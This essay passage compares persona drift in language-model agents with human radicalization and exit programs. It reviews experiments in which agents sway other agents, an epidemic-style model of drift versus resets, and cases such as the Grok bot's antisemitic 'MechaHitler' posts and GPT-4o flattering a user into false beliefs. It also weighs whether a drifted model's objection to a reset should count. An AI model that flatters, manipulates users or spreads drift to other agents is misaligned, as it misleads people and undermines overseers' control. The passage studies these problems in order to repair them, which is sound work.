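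A second Egyptian group, al-Jihad, had more difficulty. Hamzawy and Grebowski (2010) credit both groups with giving up violence, but al-Jihad was so fragmented that its revised ideas spread poorly, and much of the wider movement still condoned violence. Collective exit seems to work better when members recognize the same leaders.

For agents, the nearest equivalent is to restore the whole group at once, along with any files it shares. This is an inference from comparing the two kinds of case. Engineers would need to find any agents that were still drifted, though they would not have to persuade them to change.

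### How one agent shifts another

Seckin and colleagues found in the radicalization experiment described earlier that even a single companion can shift an agent. An agent called the influencer tried to sway 3,309 simulated people, after first finding out what each one cared about. Each simulated person also picked the opinion it cared about least from a list of ten, which included the opinion that mountains are more inspiring than beaches.

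The influencer then worked on one belief or the other in separate conversations. Every five turns out of 30, the researchers asked six questions and kept the answers out of the conversation:

- how important the belief was;
- how warmly the person felt toward its supporters and opponents;
- how much money they would give to support it;
- how many hours a week they would spend on it;
- whether they would join a protest for it that might turn violent;
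- whether they would go to war for it.

To compare the two approaches, the researchers subtracted the result of a neutral control conversation from each and then took the difference:

advantage of reinforcement = (existing belief − its control) − (new belief − its control)

This advantage grew during the conversation. Promoting a new belief had a small effect on willingness to join a violent protest, and only after about ten turns. The researchers tried several styles of influence, from emotional appeals to simple agreement, and none was best on every measure.

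The shift also spread to a related belief, while answers about the least important opinion stayed low. This suggests that the model was not just giving higher numbers to every question. But the model had itself written the related belief when asked for one that followed naturally from the first, and some pairs were very close. For example, one person believed that time outdoors improves well-being, and the related belief was that fresh air and hard work promote clarity. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far a shift would spread among loosely connected beliefs.

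In the main experiment, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played human characters, and a default persona might respond differently. The basic pattern also appeared in Qwen3 8B, another small model. The researchers did not test whether the new views lasted.

Incomplete resets are a concern when a restored agent returns to the same group. If traces of the drifted view remain in the agent's saved memory, the group can reinforce them, which is easier than instilling a new belief. Even if the reset removes every trace, the group could still persuade the agent to adopt the view again.

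### Five extremists among 104 agents

A group has more ways to exert influence than a single companion. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (October 2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues placed five fixed extremists in a network of 104 agents, each with six neighbors on average. (This is not the Chen who introduced persona vectors.) In the main scenario, a congressional election, agents answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7, such as how willing they were to share an unverified claim of election fraud.

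The extremists had instructions to give the same extreme answers in every round. The other 99 agents had ordinary personas and kept diaries, which they could read in later rounds. All the agents in a run used the same model. The table shows how far the average answer moved toward the extremists' position.

| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
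| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 1.15 | 0.90 |

These averages include the extremists' own answers, which add about 0.2 points to each final average. The first three models stopped after two rounds because their answers had settled, while Claude ran for five rounds.

The ordinary agents entered the first round with their original personas and no diary entries from earlier rounds, much like agents after a complete reset. In three of the four models, essentially all of the drift occurred in that round. An agent reset after it would return to neighbors who had already shifted, so it would probably drift again just as quickly.

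Claude is an exception, because most of its drift disappeared without outside remedy while the extremists were still in the group. Chen and colleagues found no refusals or disclaimers in the transcripts, so they rule out safety guardrails as the reason. Writing a diary may have led the agents to reconsider. Or the extremists, which also ran on Claude, may have argued less forcefully as the rounds went on, even though their ratings were fixed. Putting extremists that run on another model among ordinary Claude agents would help separate these explanations. If the diaries did help, frequent resets could backfire by returning agents to the stage when they were easiest to shift.

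The study's main weakness is that it measured changes in opinion only against a survey taken before the agents interacted. It did not include a run in which 104 ordinary agents discussed the election without extremists, so some of the drift may have come from the scenario or the discussion itself.

Results from a financial-crisis scenario add to this doubt. The ordinary agents moved 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. If the extremists caused the whole shift, their number would probably matter more. But the software passed their message from neighbor to neighbor by a fixed rule, and every agent it reached became a new source, so a single extremist could eventually reach much of the network. Either way, it is unclear whether removing some of the extremists would help.

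Chen and colleagues did include a proper baseline in a different test, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but either can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. With GPT-5.5, the share of cooperative moves fell from 95.4 percent without extremists to 83.0 percent with them.

Much of that drop can be explained without contagion. Five extremists who always defect would lower the rate by about 4.6 points through their own moves (5/104 × 95.4). If their opponents always defected in return, the rate would fall by roughly another 4.6 points. The remaining 3 points or so would have to come from ordinary agents defecting against each other. The extremists' influence apparently spread beyond their own games, but far less than one would expect from the opinion scores.

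### A simple model of influence and resets

Whether resets can keep up with influence depends on how fast each happens. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a model from epidemiology in which a reset agent session can become "infected" again because recovery gives no lasting immunity. In the model, unsafe behavior can spread widely if each affected session passes it on to more than one other, on average, before it recovers or is contained. They did not measure the rates of spread and recovery in a real system.

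A simpler model of the same kind shows what this means for a group of agents. The numbers are invented for illustration:

dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − γx

x is the share of agents that have drifted, and dx/dt is how fast that share changes. β (beta), the rate of influence, is the number of agents that one drifted agent would shift per hour if all the others were undrifted. γ (gamma), the reset rate, is the fraction of drifted agents that engineers restore per hour. The first term contains both x and 1 − x because a shift happens only when a drifted agent influences an undrifted one.

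The share stops changing when the two terms are equal. If some agents have drifted, this happens at:

x = 1 − γ/β

With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per hour, x = 1 − 0.1/0.3 = 2/3, so two-thirds of the group stays drifted however long the resets continue. Every reset works, but the restored agent returns to a group in which two-thirds of the others have drifted, so its own risk of drifting is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 per hour. On average, it drifts again after 5 hours and stays drifted for 10 hours until its next reset, so it is drifted two-thirds of the time.

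If engineers raise γ to 0.4, resets outpace influence and drift dies out. The drifted share falls from two-thirds to 10 percent after about 11 hours and to 1 percent after about 31 hours.

Resetting everyone at once is the equivalent of a collective exit. In this model, a group with no drifted agents stays that way. But if engineers reset a group of 100, miss one drifted agent and go back to the slower rate of γ = 0.1, half the group will have drifted again after about 26 hours, according to the equation. The equation describes averages, and chance matters when only one drifted agent is left. The drift then has roughly a one-in-three chance (γ/β) of dying out before it spreads widely.

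Engineers can also reduce β, the rate of influence. With γ still at 0.1, drift would die out if they cut β by more than two-thirds. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) gives some reason to think this is possible. It found that ideas that lead agents to pass them on could spread through a group and persist in saved files after context wipes. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Frontier models were mostly less susceptible, and so were agents that already had a task or an identity.

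A warning that protects a restored agent after it returns to the group could therefore help more than another reset. But the warning was about self-spreading ideas, which an agent may be able to recognize. It could have more trouble noticing gradual drift toward the group's tone or habits.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a reset works on every drifted agent, but fixed extremists, like those in the 104-agent study, would not change. If f is their share of the group and y is the share of ordinary agents that have drifted, the equation becomes:

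dy/dt = β(y + f)(1 − f − y) − γy

With five extremists among 104 agents and the faster reset rate of 0.4, y settles at about 0.09, so around nine ordinary agents would be drifted at any time. The drift would never die out because the extremists would keep restarting it. To end it, engineers would have to remove the extremists or block their messages.

The model also leaves out shared memory. A restored agent might read a drifted file as soon as it returns and drift again before any other agent contacts it. If this happened after half of all resets, the effective reset rate would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and a third of the group would stay drifted instead of none. A file could also restart the drift after engineers had reset every agent, so the group would no longer be safe at x = 0.

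The model also includes influence in only one direction, from drifted agents to undrifted ones. Undrifted agents might help drifted ones recover, as friends outside a movement sometimes do for its members. If they did this at rate δ (delta), β in the original equation would become β − δ, and fewer resets would be enough. Recovery without outside help, which Claude showed, would add to γ.

Finally, the model treats every agent as equally likely to influence every other, but the agents in the 104-agent study had particular neighbors. If all of a restored agent's neighbors had drifted, it would face the full rate of 0.3 per hour, even if most of the group was normal. Restoring the neighbors at the same time would lower that risk. Researchers could test this by clearing only one drifted agent's diary in one run, clearing its neighbors' diaries as well in another, and comparing how far that agent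 moved in the next round.

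## Where the comparison fails

Anyone who uses deradicalization research to design repairs for drifted models relies on an argument from analogy. It has three premises:

1. Drift and radicalization have similar causes.
2. The remedies act on those causes in similar ways.
3. Researchers know which remedies work for people.

If all three premises are true, lessons about what works for people should carry over to models. No published work appears to make the whole argument, and each premise faces a serious objection. Even if the premises held, somebody would still have to decide what counts as recovery.

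### What drives the change

Many exit programs assume that an extremist group gave its members something they needed. Under the theory of personal significance, a program can help by offering them another source of significance. *Mandatory participation in programs to counter violent extremism* (Cherney, De Rooy and Eggins, 2021) describes a British example, the Desistance and Disengagement Programme, which tries to meet convicted and suspected terrorists' needs for identity, self-esteem, meaning and purpose.

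Nobody has shown that models drift because of an unmet need comparable to those a mentor or a job can satisfy in a person. Lu and colleagues trace drift mainly to the user's latest message, and Understanding AI to the pattern in the context. Neither account includes such a need.

The attention that a bot called @grok received in July 2025 may be the closest thing to a motive, but the bot's behavior can be explained without supposing that it wanted approval. The bot, which runs on xAI's Grok model and posts on the social network X, began making antisemitic comments and said it would prefer the name "MechaHitler" to another that a user had suggested. That post drew a lot of attention, and the bot started using the name in other conversations, much as a recruit might play up to a new group of friends. However, the bot could read other users' posts, so their reactions became part of its context,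 and its instructions included "keep it engaging". The Grok chatbot on xAI's website did not change in the same way, perhaps because it had no such feedback.

A researcher who spoke to Understanding AI suggested another possible cause of drift. Developers train some assistants to deny having preferences, although models do seem to have some. This conflict might make a model more likely to switch to a persona that claims to be conscious. If so, the drift would come from a conflict left by training, not from anything like a need for company.

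A defender of the analogy can reply that not everyone turns to extremism out of need or conviction either. In *Lessons for Prevent*, Anderson (2025) points out that even in groups with a clear ideology, people who joined through criminal contacts, resentment, friends or family may outnumber the ideologues. Lord Anderson was then the interim commissioner for Prevent, the British government program that includes Channel. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) says that a significant number of people referred to Prevent have no identified ideology.

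If people's company and circumstances explain much of radicalization, it has more in common with persona drift, and part of the comparison holds. That similarity supports borrowing ideas about surroundings, such as which other agents a model talks to, but it gives no reason to think that friendship or a sense of purpose would help a model.

### A person cannot go back to a saved version

An exit program works with one continuing person, who remembers the group and lives with the program's effects. Engineers can copy a model, test several remedies at once on the copies, and return to a saved version if none of them works. They can also discard the drifted model instead of reforming it.

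Engineers can test a remedy for a drifted persona by replaying the same conversation with and without it, while exit programs rarely have a control group. An exit program's failures can also take years to appear. In a case Anderson reviewed, Ali Harbi Ali murdered the British MP Sir David Amess in 2021, more than five years after his last contact with Prevent.

A model restored from a saved version also has no memory of having drifted. People who leave a movement remember doing so, and the client-coaches at EXIT Sweden can draw on those memories.

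The break with the past is less complete than this suggests. Agents with saved notes carry some of their history into the next session, and restoring a model does not undo its effect on the user. Understanding AI describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent weeks developing a mathematical framework with GPT-4o. The model told him that it could break all known encryption, and he contacted computer scientists to warn them. It is unclear whether persona drift caused this. If it did, a new chat would have restored the model but left Brooks convinced, and his next messages might have started the drift again.

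Copying a model can also multiply a mistake, because a flaw in the weights is present in every copy, whereas one person's relapse does not make everyone else in a program relapse. The objection from continuity is strongest for a chatbot without memory, and weaker for an agent that keeps notes and works with the same people for months.

### What consent contributes

Exit programs also depend, to varying degrees, on people's willingness to take part. Channel is voluntary, and a parent or guardian must consent for anyone under 18. According to the Home Office, people who decline may receive other kinds of support, while the police manage any risk.

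Most writers on the subject favor voluntary programs for practical reasons. According to Cherney and colleagues, these writers argue that people have to be open to new ideas to change their minds, and that compulsion may make them resentful and more entrenched. People may also pretend to cooperate. Usman Khan had to take part in the Desistance and Disengagement Programme as a condition of his release.

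The evidence for this view is thin. Cherney and colleagues searched two databases of evaluations and found none that measured the effect of a mandatory program for extremists. Research on violent and sexual offenders gave mixed results. In systematic reviews of treatment for sex offenders, entering voluntarily made no difference to sexual reoffending.

Voluntary programs also miss people. In Norway, only 9 of 34 eligible prisoners had registered for a mentoring scheme. The specialist who met Ali for Channel was wary of pressing him too hard at their first meeting, in case he refused to come back. Ali concealed his beliefs, and the further meetings that police had commissioned never took place.

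Some practitioners told Anderson they wanted the power to compel attendance, because people who refuse may be among those who most need help. Most practitioners opposed this. They said Channel wins the consent of participants and the wider public more easily because it is voluntary, and that people who refuse at first sometimes accept later.

The practical case for consent does not apply to a context reset or an activation cap, because neither needs the model's cooperation. Asking the model for consent would also tell us little, since its answer could depend on the persona it had at the time. A drifted model that claims to be awakening might object to a reset and then approve of it afterwards, and it is unclear why either answer should count as the model's own.

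The moral case for requiring consent is harder to dismiss. Consent protects people's right to make up their own minds, so it matters for a model only if the model has interests of its own. Lu and colleagues do not discuss consent, but they leave room for doubt about whether models have interests, since they prefer nuanced answers about machine consciousness to outright denial. If models do have interests, the ease of resetting them would not be enough to justify doing it.

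### How much there is to borrow

Even if the causes and remedies were similar, evaluations of exit programs would offer few reliable lessons for restoring personas. Horgan and Braddock found that no program had even identified valid and reliable signs of success.

Pettinger (2017), in *De-radicalization and Counter-radicalization*, adds that some of the best results come from programs with unusually willing participants. The German program EXIT reports that only 2 or 3 percent of its clients reoffend, but these clients contacted it because they wanted to leave extremism. In Mauritania, the most radical prisoners refused to take part, so the program's good results did not include them.

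Anderson nevertheless considers it beyond dispute that Channel can turn some people away from terrorism. The report includes four examples that Anderson's team verified from official files or by speaking to the specialists involved. These examples show that an intervention can work, but not how often it does or which part of it was responsible.

Researchers know more about how programs misjudge people. Cherney and colleagues describe men in Dresden and Vienna who, like Khan, seemed to be cooperating. The men apparently deceived the staff working with them before carrying out attacks. Warnings about judging recovery can be useful for models even if nobody knows which programs work, but ideas about treatment carry over only as hypotheses for engineers to test.

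### Who decides what counts as recovery

A program can achieve its goal and still move people toward the wrong outlook. Pettinger argues that deradicalization lets governments decide which religious and political views are acceptable. The authorities might have put the suffragettes through a preventive program if such programs had existed then. Pettinger also quotes an Australian prison official who said that two imams had to go because they were "not doing and saying the right things".

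Other critics object to intervening before anyone has broken the law. Van Gorp (2013) argues in *Democracy and deradicalisation programmes* that governments have no legal ground to intervene against people who develop radical ideas but commit no crimes. *The Prevent paradox* argues that Prevent represses the formation of non-liberal political outlooks.

The programs' main reply is that they target terrorism, not opinions. The Home Office describes Prevent as a way to protect people from being drawn into terrorism, and says a referral does not create a criminal record. Some programs avoid judging beliefs. Danish prison programs, for example, forbid case managers from asking questions that might intrude on a participant's political opinions.

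Anderson also thinks the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that Prevent unfairly targets Muslims. Concerns about Islamist ideology accounted for 13 percent of referrals in 2023–24, twice the Muslim share of the population but well below the Islamist share of terrorist attacks. In a survey published in 2020, 80 percent of British Muslims gave Prevent full or qualified support after hearing a neutral description of it, compared with 85 percent of the wider population. Anderson still thinks that Prevent is the wrong program for countering extremism in general, and that it must be justified to the public.

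The reply is convincing for programs that aim only at disengagement from violence, because the law already forbids violence. It is weaker for programs that teach a state-approved version of religion, as Saudi Arabia's does.

Developers set the baseline for models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank an early assistant's replies by how well they followed the company's guidelines, and Anthropic describes the character it wants for Claude in what it calls a constitution. Developers often judge for themselves whether a model has kept to the character they chose. Critics see a similar problem in Britain, where Prevent Watch's *The Home Office marks its own homework* (2026) argues that the Prevent commissioner's new terms of reference do not make the role independent.

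Restoring a model's default persona cannot correct flaws in that default. According to Lu and colleagues, the assistant persona is a mix of many character types, and without care it could carry unwanted associations or lack the nuance difficult situations need. They treat building a good persona and keeping a model close to it as separate problems. If a model is too agreeable from the start, resetting it will make it too agreeable again. GPT-4o called one of Brooks's early remarks "incredibly insightful", before weeks of conversation could have changed its manner.

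The operator's instructions can also cause the problem. xAI blamed @grok's behavior on an unauthorized update that added new instructions, including one that described the bot as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Repeating those instructions to restore the assigned persona would have reinforced a likely cause of the behavior.

Restoration can also suppress harmless role-play. Lu and colleagues found that the zealot and the poet were both among the roles least like the default persona in two of their models. In Qwen, the comedian was too. Correcting a model toward the assistant may therefore make it less like a poet as well as less like a zealot.

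A justified change of view is harder to recognize in a model. In the conversation about consciousness, Lu and colleagues concluded that Qwen was flattering the user rather than engaging in a "genuine reckoning" with the question. Its replies support that conclusion, since it dismissed a worried relative by saying "she can't see what you see". But pressing a model to reflect on itself tends to move it away from its default persona, and nothing in their results shows that the axis can distinguish sound reflection from flattery. If a developer had trained its assistant to deny having any inner states, restoring the default would restore the denial, whatever the evidence. The capped Qwen only hedged, which Lu and colleagues considered appropriate.

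Engineers can copy a model, which gives them a test that exit programs lack. To check whether a user's argument or the flattery and pressure around it changed the model's answer, they could give a fresh copy only the user's best argument. If the copy reached the same conclusion, the argument might have changed the first model's answer, and engineers would have a reason to examine that answer before restoring the default.
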